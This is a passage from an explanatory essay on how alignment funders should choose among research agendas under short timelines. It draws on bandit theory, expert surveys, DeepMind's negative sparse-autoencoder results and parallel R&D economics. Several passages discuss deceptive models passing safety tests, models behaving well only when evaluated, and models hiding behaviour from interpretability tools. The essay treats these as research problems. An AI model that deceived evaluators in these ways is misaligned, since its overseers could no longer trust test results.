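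In *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration*, Sadeghiyeh, Wang and colleagues (2020) gave the task to 82 students. In each game, they chose between two slot machines whose payouts varied around different, unknown averages. The experimenters dictated the first four plays, and the player then had either one free choice or six. A player with six could use what the first one revealed when making the other five, but a player with only one had no later choice in which to use new information.

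The researchers compared the first free choice in the short and long games. When players had seen two payouts from each machine, they chose the one with the lower average 28.8% of the time in short games and 35.5% in long ones, a modest effect (*d* = 0.40). When they had seen one payout from one machine and three from the other, they chose the less familiar machine 51.5% of the time in short games and 54.9% in long ones. Choosing the less familiar machine is the more deliberate sort of exploration, but this effect was smaller (*d* = 0.24) and could have been chance (*p* = 0.084).

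A larger experiment, reported in Dubois and Hauser's *Value-free random exploration is linked to impulsivity* (2022), found clearer effects. The 580 participants picked apples from three trees, aiming for the biggest, in games that allowed either one pick or six. They chose the tree with the best record 52% of the time when they had one pick and 42% of the time on the first of six (effect size *r* = 0.80). They chose a tree whose fruit they had never seen 37% of the time with one pick and 46% on the first of six (*r* = 0.75). Exploring more meant that the first of the six apples was smaller on average than the single apple in the short games, but the average over all six picks was higher (*r* = 0.86).

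The pattern describes people in general better than it describes any one person. Witte, Thalmann and Schulz (2025), in *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality*, gave the Horizon Task to 236 people and retested 175 of them six weeks later. The group sought more information in the long games both times, but individual scores for this tendency were unstable, with a reliability of only 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

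So people tend to explore more when they will have more chances to use what they find. This doesn't show what a research field should do. The experimenters designed the long games to reward exploring, so the players' success in them isn't evidence that exploring helps elsewhere. Players also knew exactly how many choices they had left and saw each result immediately. The experiments varied *n* but not *k*, since one pick always revealed one apple, so they can't show whether people respond to the ratio between the two. If funders behave like the players, they may explore less whenever the deadline feels close, even when a test is short enough to be worthwhile.

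### When only the final choice counts

Everything so far has added up benefits year by year. Theorists measure losses in this setting with *cumulative regret*, the total payoff a player loses by not using the best option every time. If the best option has an average payoff of μ\* and the player uses option *I*ₜ on trial *t*, the cumulative regret after *n* trials is the sum of μ\* − μ(*I*ₜ) over those trials. *Simple regret* counts only the option *J* that the player recommends after the *n* trials, and it equals μ\* − μ(*J*).

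Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, illustrate the difference with two kinds of product test. In a trial for a severe disease, a wrong treatment harms patients, so cumulative regret matters. A cosmetics company testing several formulas for a cream cares only about the one it finally sells.

The result of the worked example changes if only the agenda in use at the deadline counts. Staying with the favourite then gives 5, while a completed test gives 6.5 on average, even if it finishes the day before the deadline. If the test doesn't finish, the field returns to the favourite and loses nothing. A two-year test with two years left, which lost 2.6 units under the earlier measure, now gains 1.5.

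Bubeck and colleagues proved that the two goals conflict. Suppose a strategy keeps expected cumulative regret within a constant multiple of some function ε(*n*), whatever the options' success rates. Take any three or more options with different success rates, all below 100%. For at least one way of ordering those options, the strategy's expected simple regret is at least

(Δ/2)*e*^(−*D*ε(*n*)),

where Δ is the gap between the best option and the next best, and *D* is a constant that doesn't depend on *n*. The smaller ε(*n*) is, the higher this floor. The best strategies for cumulative regret achieve ε(*n*) = ln *n*, and their simple regret can then fall no faster than a power of *n*. If the player just tries every option equally often and recommends the one with the best record, simple regret falls exponentially.

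The proof relies on runs of bad luck. Suppose there are three options and 150 trials, and the best option succeeds half the time. A strategy that avoids losses along the way quickly gives up on anything that starts badly, perhaps after five trials. The best option has a 1 in 32 chance of failing its first five trials, in which case the player recommends something else. If the trials are divided equally, the best option gets 50 and will almost never fail all of them. The corresponding danger for a research field is that an agenda is permanently abandoned after a poor first year.

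Bubeck and colleagues warn that this result is for large *n*. With small or moderate numbers of trials, strategies designed for low cumulative regret can also do better on simple regret. A field with a near deadline can run only a few tests, which is where the theorem gives the least guidance. With five options and twenty trials, their general guarantee for equal division limits expected simple regret to 1.13, which rules out nothing because payoffs in their model only run from 0 to 1.

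*Revisiting Simple Regret* (Zhao, Stephens and colleagues, 2023) studies this situation, including the case where there are more options than trials. Its results are somewhat more encouraging, because if many options are nearly as good as the best, the number of trials needed to find a good one may not grow with the number of options. However, a player with so few trials can end up with a good option without being able to verify that it is good, which would be a serious drawback for a developer who has to decide whether a powerful system is safe to deploy.

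### Which measure fits alignment

Alignment work resembles both the disease and the cream. Monitoring tools and written specifications protect the users of every model that developers release before the deadline. If a field neglects them for two years to test something else, people are less safe during those two years, so cumulative regret is the right measure. But most of the danger may come at one critical time, perhaps when AI systems overtake their human supervisors, which is when Irving expects a marked change. In that case, simple regret is a better measure, because the outcome depends on whether the method in use at that time works.

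A funder can give weight to both. Let the quality of the agenda at the deadline count for as much as *W* extra years of ordinary use. Testing in the worked example then gains

1.5*n* − 2.8*k* + 1.5*W*.

With three years left and a two-year test, this comes to 1.5*W* − 1.1, which is positive when *W* exceeds about 0.73. So if getting the critical moment right is worth more than about nine months of ordinary safeguards, the field should run a test it would otherwise reject. Two people who both expect the deadline in three years can therefore disagree about whether to explore, because one wants steady protection and the other is mainly worried about a single event.

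### Agendas that people have to build

A defender of concentration can reasonably reply that people have to build an agenda as well as identify it. An agenda may need years of work after the field chooses it before developers can use it, whereas a company that chooses a face cream after two years of tests can start making it at full quality straight away.

Suppose that only the final result counts, that either agenda needs three years of work to be usable, and that two years of work on the alternative show whether it is any good. If it isn't, the field has to start the favourite from scratch and needs five years in all. If the deadline is between three and five years away, there is no time to switch, and the field must finish the poor alternative. Testing then gives 3.7 on average, against 5 for the favourite. Testing gives 6.5 only if the deadline is at least five years away. A near deadline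 therefore again counts against exploration, even when only the final result counts.

The loss from a failed test of another agenda is smaller if the favourite agenda is already in use. Developers already monitor their models, for example, so if a two-year test of something else failed, they would still have today's monitoring tools and would miss only two years of improvements.

*Best Arm Identification for Stochastic Rising Bandits* (Mussi, Montenegro and colleagues, 2023) models a choice between options that improve with use. An option's expected payoff rises each time someone uses it, in steps that never get larger. One application is software that must choose between several learning algorithms while still tuning them. The best option is the one that would have the highest expected payoff at the end if the player had used nothing else, so it depends on the budget, meaning the total number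 of trials.

An invented example shows how this affects exploration. After *t* years of the field's work, agenda A is worth 6*t*/(*t* + 1) and agenda B is worth 12*t*/(*t* + 5). A improves quickly and then levels off, while B improves more slowly but eventually becomes worth more. The table gives the value of the better agenda at the deadline.

| Years of work in all | All on A | All on B | Half on each |
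|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.0 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 8.0 | 6.0 |

With two or four years, dividing the effort equally is worse than committing to either agenda, even the wrong one. With ten years, dividing it is better than committing to the wrong agenda but still much worse than committing to the right one. Mussi and colleagues' bound on simple regret reflects the same tradeoff. It adds the probability of recommending the wrong option to the growth that the best option missed while the player was trying others. More exploration reduces the first term and increases the second. They also prove that no strategy can reliably find the best option unless the budget is large enough. This result supports concentration more than any other from bandit theory, because it means that a field with very little time may have to commit without knowing which agenda is best.

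An agenda's rate of improvement is a better guide to whether the field should commit to it than its current value. After one year of work on each agenda, A is worth 3 and B is worth 2. Backing A at that point would be right if the field had two years of work in all, but wrong if it had four or ten. In its second year of work, A gains 1.0 and B gains 1.4, so B is catching up. One of the algorithms that Mussi and colleagues propose projects each option's recent growth in a straight line to the end of the budget, adds an allowance for noise, and tries the option with the highest total next.

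The projection works because growth in their model never speeds up, so extending recent results in a straight line gives the most an option could still achieve. They note that learning becomes harder to guarantee without this assumption. The assumption seems reasonable for monitoring tools, where the easy improvements probably come early. Mathematical work on agents may produce nothing usable for years and then a great deal, or never produce anything. A slow start would be weak evidence about such an agenda, and people in the field would have to judge it on the strength of its ideas.

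## Judging whether the most promising agenda can be identified

Premise 3 of the argument for concentration is that researchers can already identify the most promising agenda. To trust their choice, a funder would want a measure of success that applies to every agenda, evidence from today's models, and a reason to think this evidence carries over to more capable models.

Alignment agendas rarely share a measure of progress. Monitoring researchers can count the deceptions a monitor catches, while agent foundations researchers may regard a better definition of a goal as progress. A funder can ask both to estimate the chance that their work prevents a disaster, but no experiment measures that chance directly. The evidence is also uneven, because developers can test monitors on existing models, whereas much of agent foundations concerns systems that nobody has built. A ranking that gives weight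 to test results will therefore tend to favour agendas that are easy to test now.

The hardest thing to show is that evidence from tests carries over to untested conditions. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, describes alignment as a problem of proving absence, because researchers have to show that a system won't do something catastrophic even in conditions that no test reproduced. Aircraft engineers have a similar task, but they have long records of failure and can test parts until they break, whereas nobody can ethically run a potentially catastrophic AI system until it fails. A capable model may also behave well only because it is being evaluated.

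Suppose a well-behaved model passes a safety test 95% of the time and a deceptive one passes 20% of the time. Someone who starts at even odds and sees a pass should be 83% confident that the model is well behaved. If a later deceptive model hides its intentions well enough to pass 90% of the time, a pass justifies only 51% confidence. The agenda that produced the test would have an equally good record in both cases.

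### How far specialists agree

The most detailed ranking comes from *Expert Survey* (2025), published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of AI safety and security, and 53 took part between December 2024 and March 2025. Participants chose the categories they knew and scored each area from 1 to 5 for importance and tractability. The importance score measured how strongly they agreed that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, such as more than 100 deaths. The tractability score measured how strongly they agreed that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. An area's "promise" is the product of its two average scores, with a maximum of 25.

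Enough people rated 76 of the areas for a ranking. These five are close to agendas discussed earlier.

| Area | Rank | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4 | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 13 | 4.38 (8) | 4.00 (7) | 17.50 |
| Debate | 32 | 4.10 (10) | 3.50 (10) | 14.35 |
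| Decision theory and rational agency | 53 | 3.70 (10) | 3.20 (10) | 11.84 |
| Feature and circuit analysis | 60 | 3.43 (7) | 3.17 (6) | 10.86 |

The ranks that make monitoring look like a clear favourite among these are less reliable than they appear. Different people rated different areas, usually ones close to their own work, so a high score may partly reflect generous raters. The top-ranked area, which concerns how new abilities emerge as models grow, had only three ratings for importance, all of them 5, and would have come sixth if one had been a 3. The tractability question also puts research that needs more than two years or $10 million at a disadvantage, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge. The ranking is therefore not independent evidence that short timelines should favour quick projects.

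The surveyed specialists also disagreed about feature and circuit analysis, which tries to identify the concepts and mechanisms inside a network. Its ratings had a variance of 2.56, the second-highest of any area, and its ratings for importance alone had a variance of 2.95. With seven raters, the average importance rating has a standard error of about 0.65, so a larger sample could plausibly have put that average anywhere from 2.1 to 4.7. Ratings for validating and applying interpretability methods had a variance of only 0.44, among the lowest in the survey. The raters largely agreed that people should find out whether interpretability is useful, but they disagreed about whether mapping a network's internals was important.

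Some disagreements about agendas stem from broader views of AI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts who fell into two groups, one seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. A person in the first group has little reason to fund worst-case research, even if it is going well. Only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that advanced AI systems with very different goals would probably pursue some of the same subgoals, such as survival. So some of them may rank agendas without knowing the problem those agendas address.

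People who work on these risks full time are also divided. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* covers 59 people who attended a summit on existential risk in 2026. Those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards putting more resources into preventing takeover by misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned towards fewer. In memos for the event, some argued that alignment could be solvable and that developers had substantially reduced the worrying signs in recent models. Others thought current models were meaningfully misaligned. They also disagreed about whether handing alignment research to AI is a strategy or just a hope. People who disagree about how well current methods work are unlikely to agree on which agenda is most promising. One critic estimated that the invited group represented only about 30% of thinking on the subject, so the whole field may be even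 more divided.

The promise of mechanistic interpretability depends partly on whether deceptive AI systems will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from its tools. In CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking?*, 84% of respondents to a public poll agreed that they will. A panel of 14 researchers averaged +0.4 on a scale from −5 to +5, with a standard deviation of 2.6. One panellist thought it would happen only if developers applied strong training pressure or gave the systems a lot of control over training. CaML works on compassion in AI systems, and several of its panellists specialise in animal welfare, so these results are weak evidence about what interpretability researchers think.

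Researchers do seem to know how promising their colleagues find different agendas. In an earlier survey, AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, they predicted the community's views with impressive accuracy. The same researchers didn't think the field was on track to solve alignment. A funder who interviews a few of them can probably learn which agenda is most popular, but the fact that they can predict each other's opinions is no evidence that those opinions are right.

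### How Google DeepMind changed its mind about sparse autoencoders

In 2025, one of the best-known interpretability teams lowered the priority of a leading method. This decision shows what kind of evidence can change a ranking and how much room for disagreement that evidence still leaves.

As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A single number rarely corresponds to a recognisable concept. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second network that learns to rewrite each list **x** as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary:

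**x** ≈ *f*₁**d**₁ + *f*₂**d**₂ + … + *f*ₘ**d**ₘ.

Each **d** is a direction in the space of activations, and each *f* measures how strongly that feature is present. In a common version, training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the *f*s, which pushes most of them to zero. Researchers don't specify which concepts the SAE should find, so they look at the text that activates each feature and try to work out what it represents. Some hoped to get a complete list of a model's concepts and search it for dangerous ones.

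In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried SAEs on a practical task where they should help, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. They trained two detectors on some prompts and tested them on new kinds of jailbreak (tricks that get a model to ignore its rules). One was a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the model's activations and flags the prompt if the total is high enough. The other was a sparse probe, which could use only a few SAE features. The team expected the sparse probe to do better on new jailbreaks because it had fewer chances to learn accidental patterns in the training prompts.

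The linear probes were nearly perfect, and the SAE probes did worse. The team gave basic SAE research a lower priority partly because of this result.

Other experiments pointed the same way. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) found that SAEs at first looked promising for tasks such as spotting poor-quality datasets, but that simple methods without SAEs achieved similar results. The paper did not rule out other uses. The confirmation is only partly independent, since Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both projects. A companion post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, calls the results "substantially more negative" than those the researchers had published a few months earlier, and warns that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to performance on the tasks people care about. If so, researchers could have spent years improving SAEs by a measure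 that poorly predicted their usefulness.

Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, posted an exchange in which Nanda explained that the jailbreak test was only part of his reasoning. Several other practical applications had failed. Researchers had also found flaws in SAEs, including missing features and features that often did not activate when their concept was present. The few practical successes seemed contrived to him, or consisted of discovering things about a model. He thought good uses would have been easier to find if SAEs were as good as people had hoped.

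Marks thought the test was valuable but disagreed about what it showed. He argued that even an SAE that broke activations down perfectly might not produce better detectors. He thought the experiment tested whether a detector generalises better when it relies on a few sensible concepts, which isn't really a claim about SAEs. He agreed that poor reconstruction and blurry features count against SAEs specifically. But he thought that when a method that involves no interpretability does a job just as well, people should lower their opinion of interpretability as a whole. A funder who followed Nanda might move money from SAEs to other interpretability work, while one who followed Marks might move some of it out of interpretability.

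Another reader raised a more basic problem with the test, which checked whether the SAE had found a human concept of harmful intent. The model may use a slightly different concept that nearly always coincides with the human one. An SAE that captured the model's concept could then score worse than a linear probe trained on the human labels, even though it described the model more accurately. The reader suggested that a fairer test would be to predict what the model does next, such as whether it refuses a request.

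Some people still defended SAEs, mainly as a way to generate hypotheses about a model's behaviour. Marks saw more value in using them to control how a model reaches its answers when no suitable training data exist. He had worked on a system that guesses people's professions from short biographies and had come to rely on their gender. Researchers could reduce that reliance by switching off selected SAE features, without any examples labelled by gender. He conceded that deleting gendered words from the text also worked well, which made the demonstration less impressive. Another commenter doubted that the problem would arise often, because a developer willing to put that much work into interpretability could usually collect the missing data.

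The team turned away from reverse-engineering whole models in the same year. In July 2025 Nanda told Rob Wiblin of the 80,000 Hours Podcast that identifying 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would still be useful if developers combined it with other techniques. By December his team had set out its new programme in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which recommends that researchers choose a proxy task, something measurable today that stands in for a real safety goal, and try the simplest methods first. They can still follow their curiosity, but with a time limit and a proxy task at the end to check the result. Nanda drew on Anthropic's research into evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, where adjusting the activations directly had worked better than more complex methods.

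Critics of the new programme object to its measure of success. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that projects will survive because they beat simple methods on a metric, whether or not they help anyone understand the model. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* adds that the most important breakthroughs seldom have a theory of change identifiable beforehand, and asks how Newton or Darwin could have supplied one. This objection is weaker if timelines are short, because a breakthrough whose use becomes clear after twenty years would come too late. But it shows why the experiments didn't end the dispute, since someone who values understanding for what it might later make possible can accept every result and still rank SAEs higher than Nanda does.

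The evidence was unusually good for alignment research. The team could compare two methods on the same task using existing models, and it had a clear idea beforehand of which should do better. Informed people still disagreed about which agenda should lose support. Comparing monitoring with agent foundations is much harder because there is no equivalent task for testing both.

### How often the favourite is the wrong one

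Suppose a funder estimates that agenda A has a 0.30 chance of success and agenda B has a 0.20 chance. Each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.15. If the funder has no other information, the true difference is centred on 0.10 with a standard deviation of √(0.15² + 0.15²) = 0.21. B is better if the true difference is below zero, which is 0.10/0.21 = 0.47 standard deviations below the mean. A funder who chooses A therefore has a 32% chance of choosing the worse agenda.

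The table gives results for other errors. The last column shows how much the chance of success would rise, on average, if the funder could learn the true values before choosing.

| Error in each estimate | Chance that B is better | Gain from knowing the true values |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 8% | 0.3 percentage points |
| 0.10 | 24% | 2.0 points |
| 0.15 | 32% | 4.4 points |
| 0.20 | 36% | 7.0 points |

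(The figures are approximate, particularly in the last row, because a normal distribution allows chances of success below zero.)

A funder who must choose one agenda today should still choose A, whatever the error. But the error affects whether more evidence is worth gathering. With an error of 0.05, more evidence would almost never improve the choice enough to matter. With an error of 0.15, perfect information would raise the expected chance of success from 0.30 to about 0.34, which could justify a fairly expensive test if there is time to act on the result.

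The more rivals the favourite has, the less likely it is to be the best. If A's estimate is 0.30 and four other agendas each have 0.20, all with errors of 0.15, then A has only about a 39% chance of being the best. Each of the others has about a 15% chance, so A is still the most likely to be best, but it is more likely than not that one of the others is better.

The top estimate is also likely to be too high, because an agenda is more likely to rank first if its chances have been overestimated. Suppose experience suggests that agendas' true chances of success average 0.15, with a standard deviation of 0.10. A sensible funder would then lower A's estimate from 0.30 to about 0.20 and B's from 0.20 to about 0.17. This would raise the chance that B is better from 32% to 40%. Few alignment agendas have run long enough to reveal a true success rate, so the funder would have to guess the average.

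Mistakes that affect both estimates equally do less damage to the ranking. If the two errors have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because the same optimistic person made both estimates, the chance that B is better falls to 25%. The ranking is then more reliable, but both agendas may be much worse than they look, and they may fail together. Polling more experts reduces the effect of individual mistakes but not of mistakes they all share.

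### Choosing when the probabilities are unreliable

These calculations assume that the funder can estimate the probability of success and roughly how far off that estimate may be. Under deep uncertainty, people can't agree on either. Much of the disagreement in alignment is of this kind, since it concerns whether today's evidence will still apply once AI systems surpass their supervisors. The following invented figures give three agendas' chances of success if the evidence still applies and if it doesn't.

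| Agenda | If today's evidence carries over | If it does not | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improving current oversight | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Explaining models' mechanisms | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Developing new theory | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

For a funder who wants to maximise expected success, the best choice depends on *p*, the probability that the evidence carries over. Oversight is best if *p* is above 0.4, explaining mechanisms if it is between about 0.29 and 0.4, and new theory if it is lower. Christiano's 20 to 30% chance that existing methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman suggests a *p* of 0.7 to 0.8, so a funder who shares his view should choose oversight. One who shares Irving's expectation of a marked change might put *p* below 0.4. The funder can choose without knowing *p* exactly if there is good reason to think it falls within one of these ranges.

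Another approach is to choose the agenda with the smallest maximum regret. An agenda's regret is how far its chance of success falls below that of the best agenda in the same case. For example, if the evidence carries over, a funder who chose new theory has a regret of 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40. Explaining mechanisms has the smallest maximum regret, 0.15. This approach appeals to people who don't trust anyone's value of *p*, because it doesn't use one.

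Ord considers minimising regret a common mistake in planning for AI, as when people turn down a long project because they would feel foolish if AI arrived before they finished. Feeling foolish later wouldn't show that starting the project was wrong, since its potential benefit may have justified the risk. The formal rule for minimising regret has a related fault, because it still picks explaining mechanisms when the funder is 90% sure that the evidence carries over, even though oversight would then have an expected chance of success of 0.545, compared with 0.42 for explaining mechanisms.

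Adding a new agenda can also change which of the existing ones the rule selects. Suppose somebody proposes a fourth agenda with a 0.05 chance of success if the evidence carries over and 0.60 if it doesn't. The largest regret for explaining mechanisms rises to 0.45, while for new theory it stays at 0.40. The rule now selects new theory, although nothing about either agenda has changed and the fourth agenda has a larger maximum regret than both. New alignment agendas appear regularly, so a funder who followed this rule might keep changing course for no good reason.

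A third approach is to favour agendas that make the fewest and safest assumptions. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (Worley, 2019) argues that pursuing a research programme that unexpectedly fails is much worse than ignoring one that would have worked. Each additional assumption gives an agenda another way to fail. If an agenda depends on four independent assumptions, each with an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all four hold is 41%. With two such assumptions, the chance is 64%.

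When an assumption is unavoidable, Worley recommends the one that would do the least harm if false. One of his examples is whether moral facts exist. If developers build an AI system to discover moral facts and there are none, it might override people's wishes in the name of a false principle. A system that stays open to both possibilities can adjust as it learns, so he prefers that design even though it may be a less direct route to alignment.

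In the invented example, new theory depends least on whether today's evidence carries over, so a funder following this approach would probably choose it. If *p* is 0.75, that means accepting a 21% chance of success instead of 46%. The funder would also have to count the assumptions correctly, and it is easy to overlook that a theoretical agenda may assume researchers can find the right concepts, prove useful results about them and persuade companies to use them.

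Worley's argument is also weaker if timelines are short. He considers ignoring a good programme a fairly small loss because it would only delay safe AGI. But if companies will build AGI soon whether or not anyone has solved alignment, ignoring the one programme that would have worked could be catastrophic. His caution suits decisions about deploying a system better than decisions about funding research. A failed research programme wastes money and time, but the disaster he describes happens when somebody relies on it.

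For most funders, the most sensible of the three approaches is to maximise expected success using a range of values for *p*. This uses probabilities without requiring false precision. If the same agenda is best throughout the range, the funder has a favourite despite the uncertainty. If the best agenda changes within the range, the funder knows which disagreement to investigate.

### What would justify a confident ranking

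A funder could be much more confident if researchers agreed on the test before seeing the result. They would specify the task, the simple methods the agenda must beat, and the claim that would lose support if the agenda failed. Nanda and Marks might still have disagreed about the value of interpretability, but they could have settled in advance whether the jailbreak test was a test of SAEs.

Other teams would also need to repeat the important results. Navaie checked ten alignment papers for an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break the central claim, and found none. Only one person coded the papers, and the sample is so small that the true share of papers with such checks could be as high as about 28%, but they are evidently uncommon.

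Evidence about whether a method will carry over to more capable models would have to come from a record of predictions. Researchers working on an agenda could forecast how well their method will perform on the next generation of models and publish the forecast before anyone runs the test. They could also have a weak judge supervise a much stronger model on questions whose answers the researchers already know. Several correct forecasts in a row, especially on tasks where the model outperforms its supervisor, would be a good reason to trust the method on slightly more capable models, though a weaker reason if the model could recognise the tests.

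The size of the lead matters as well. With an error of 0.15 in each estimate, a funder needs a gap of about 0.35 between two agendas, such as 0.55 against 0.20, to be 95% sure of their order. With a gap of only 0.10, the errors would have to shrink to about 0.04. Researchers can sometimes reach that precision when they compare two detectors on the same set of prompts. A funder comparing whole agendas is more likely to have a slight favourite that further evidence could easily displace, because the estimates depend on how future systems will behave.

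## Deciding how many agendas to pursue at once

When a funder's favourite agenda has only a slight lead, a near deadline can be a reason to fund others as well. With plenty of time, a field can follow a *series strategy*, trying one approach and moving on to another if it fails. If there isn't time to try a second approach after the first fails, the field can still follow a *parallel strategy*, running several approaches at once in the hope that at least one works.

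### Several chances before one deadline

Weapons programmes, including the one that built the atomic bomb, have often run approaches in parallel, and economists worked out the arithmetic during the Cold War. Scherer (1966), in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects*, supposes that each of *N* approaches fails with probability *q*, that the failures are independent, and that one success is enough. The chance that at least one approach succeeds is then

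1 − *q*ᴺ.

If ten independent approaches each have a 0.2 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.89. Trying all ten takes one period of work in parallel, but up to ten periods in series. If the deadline comes after two periods, the series strategy allows only two attempts, with a 0.36 chance of success. However, the parallel strategy costs more because all ten approaches must be funded. The series strategy stops at the first success and, without a deadline, would require funding for about 4.5 approaches on average.

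The number of approaches worth funding depends on the value of success. If *N* approaches each fail independently with probability *q*, the last one matters only if all the others fail, so it raises the chance of success by *q*ᴺ⁻¹(1 − *q*). Scherer's rule is to keep adding approaches until that increase, multiplied by the value of success, is less than the cost of one more. If each approach costs $1 million and has a 0.2 chance of success, the rule justifies four approaches when success is worth $10 million and fourteen when it is worth $100 million. Preventing an AI takeover would be worth far more than any research budget, so under the same rule a funder would pay for almost any independent alignment agenda with a realistic chance of success.

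A shorter horizon is also a reason to run more approaches at once. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, looked for the most profitable plan when each approach costs $1,000 and has a 1% chance of success, and success brings in $25,000 a year. With four annual rounds of work, the best plan schedules 66 approaches a year until one succeeds. With two rounds it schedules 87 a year, and with a single round 108. But going from four rounds to one cuts the maximum number of approaches tried from 264 to 108 and the chance of success from 93% to 66%, so the extra approaches per round don't make up for the lost rounds.

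A parallel strategy also gives up the chance to learn from one test before designing the next. *Parallel and Sequential Testing of Design Alternatives* (2001), a study of product design, weighs this loss against the time saved and finds that parallel testing becomes less attractive when the tests are unreliable. Tests of alignment methods are often unreliable, which counts against pursuing many agendas at once if the field has time for several rounds of testing. If there is time for only one round, researchers can't use what they learn to design a later test.

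### Nelson's aircraft

The economist Richard Nelson studied Air Force projects at RAND, an American research organisation. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959), he recommended running projects in parallel during the early, cheaper stages of development. In his main example, as recounted by Scherer, the Air Force wants a new fighter and doesn't know which design to choose.

A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. It has a 0.4 chance of revealing a good design, which takes another $50 million and 20 months to finish. Otherwise the design is poor and takes another $100 million and 50 months. With one prototype, the average cost in millions is

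10 + 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 100 = 90,

and the same calculation for time gives 58 months.

With two prototypes in parallel, the chance that both designs are poor is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The second prototype adds $10 million but saves $12 million on average by making the expensive outcome less likely. Two prototypes are therefore cheaper and faster than one.

| Plan | Average cost | Average time |
|---|---|---|
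| One prototype | $90 million | 58 months |
| Two in parallel | $88 million | 50.8 months |
| Three in parallel | $90.8 million | 46.5 months |
| Up to three in series | $80.4 million | 65.7 months |

Scherer added the last row, the series plan, in which the Air Force builds one prototype and abandons it for a second if the design is poor. If the second is also poor, it builds a third and finishes it whatever the result. This plan is the cheapest in the table and the slowest. Building two prototypes in parallel is better if a month's delay costs more than about $0.5 million.

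Now suppose the aircraft is useless unless it is ready within 40 months. A good design takes exactly that long and a poor one takes 70 months. One prototype gives a 0.40 chance of success, two in parallel give 0.64, and three give 0.78. A second attempt in series can't start until month 20 and can't finish before month 60, so it adds nothing. With a 60-month deadline, two attempts in series would give the same 0.64 chance as two in parallel, for slightly less money.

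The number of prototypes worth building depends on the value of having an aircraft by month 40. If the Air Force stops work when no prototype is good, a second prototype is worth building when that value exceeds about $92 million, a third when it exceeds $119 million, and a fourth when it exceeds $166 million.

According to Nelson, the case for parallel projects is clearest when the technical advance is large, nobody knows which approach is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system. Alignment research meets the first two conditions, but only some agendas meet the third. A small team can try a version of debate on existing models for much less than it would cost a company to rebuild its training around debate, but agent foundations has no obvious equivalent of an early prototype test.

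### When researchers are the limit

The main objection to applying these models to alignment is that they assume spending can grow. The Air Force pays for a third prototype with another $10 million, without taking engineers from the first two. In alignment, staffing a new agenda may mean moving researchers from an existing one.

Money has recently been easier to find than experienced people. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* reports that the funder Coefficient Giving expected to make about $1 billion in AI grants in 2026, but that it had too few staff to find and assess projects, and there were too few founders to start them. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* expects between 2,000 and 2,500 people to finish AI safety research fellowships in 2026, while senior researchers who could supervise them remain scarce. MATS Research, which runs one of the fellowships, heard about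 the same shortage in 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. Its report, *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital*, explains that each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before quality suffers, even when there is money to hire more.

With a fixed budget, *Optimal parallel funding of research and development projects* (1999) warns, too many teams stretch resources too thin, while too few may miss an exceptional result. The best number depends on how quickly extra people stop helping. A curve from Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, is useful here. Suppose that an agenda with *x* researchers has a chance of success of

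*a*(1 − *e*^(−*x*/*s*)).

Here *a* is the agenda's chance of success with unlimited staff, and *s* is the number of researchers needed to reach 63% of that chance. The first few researchers provide most of the benefit if *s* is small, but the agenda can make good use of many more if *s* is large.

Take 100 equally able researchers and three agendas with *a* equal to 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. These figures, like the others in this example, are illustrations and not estimates for real agendas. If *s* is 30, putting everyone on the favourite gives a 0.29 chance of success. Dividing them 50, 30 and 20 gives the three agendas chances of 0.243, 0.126 and 0.049. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

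1 − (0.757 × 0.874 × 0.951) = 0.37.

The most promising agenda loses half its staff, but its chance of success falls by less than a sixth, and the other agendas more than make up for that drop.

If *s* is 200, pursuing the favourite alone does better, by 0.118 to 0.101. At that value, each researcher adds almost as much as the one before, so moving people to a weaker agenda loses more than it gains. The two plans are about equal when *s* is 75.

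Neither plan is necessarily the best. Kitcher shows that a community should divide its effort if it has many workers, if the methods respond quickly to extra effort, or if they are similarly promising. In this example, the best division puts *s* × 0.54 more people on the favourite than on the second agenda. (0.54 is the natural logarithm of the ratio between their odds of success, 0.30/0.70 and 0.20/0.80.) With 100 researchers, the second agenda should therefore get nobody if *s* is above about 185, and the third should get nobody if *s* is above about 46.

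### How a deadline changes the best division

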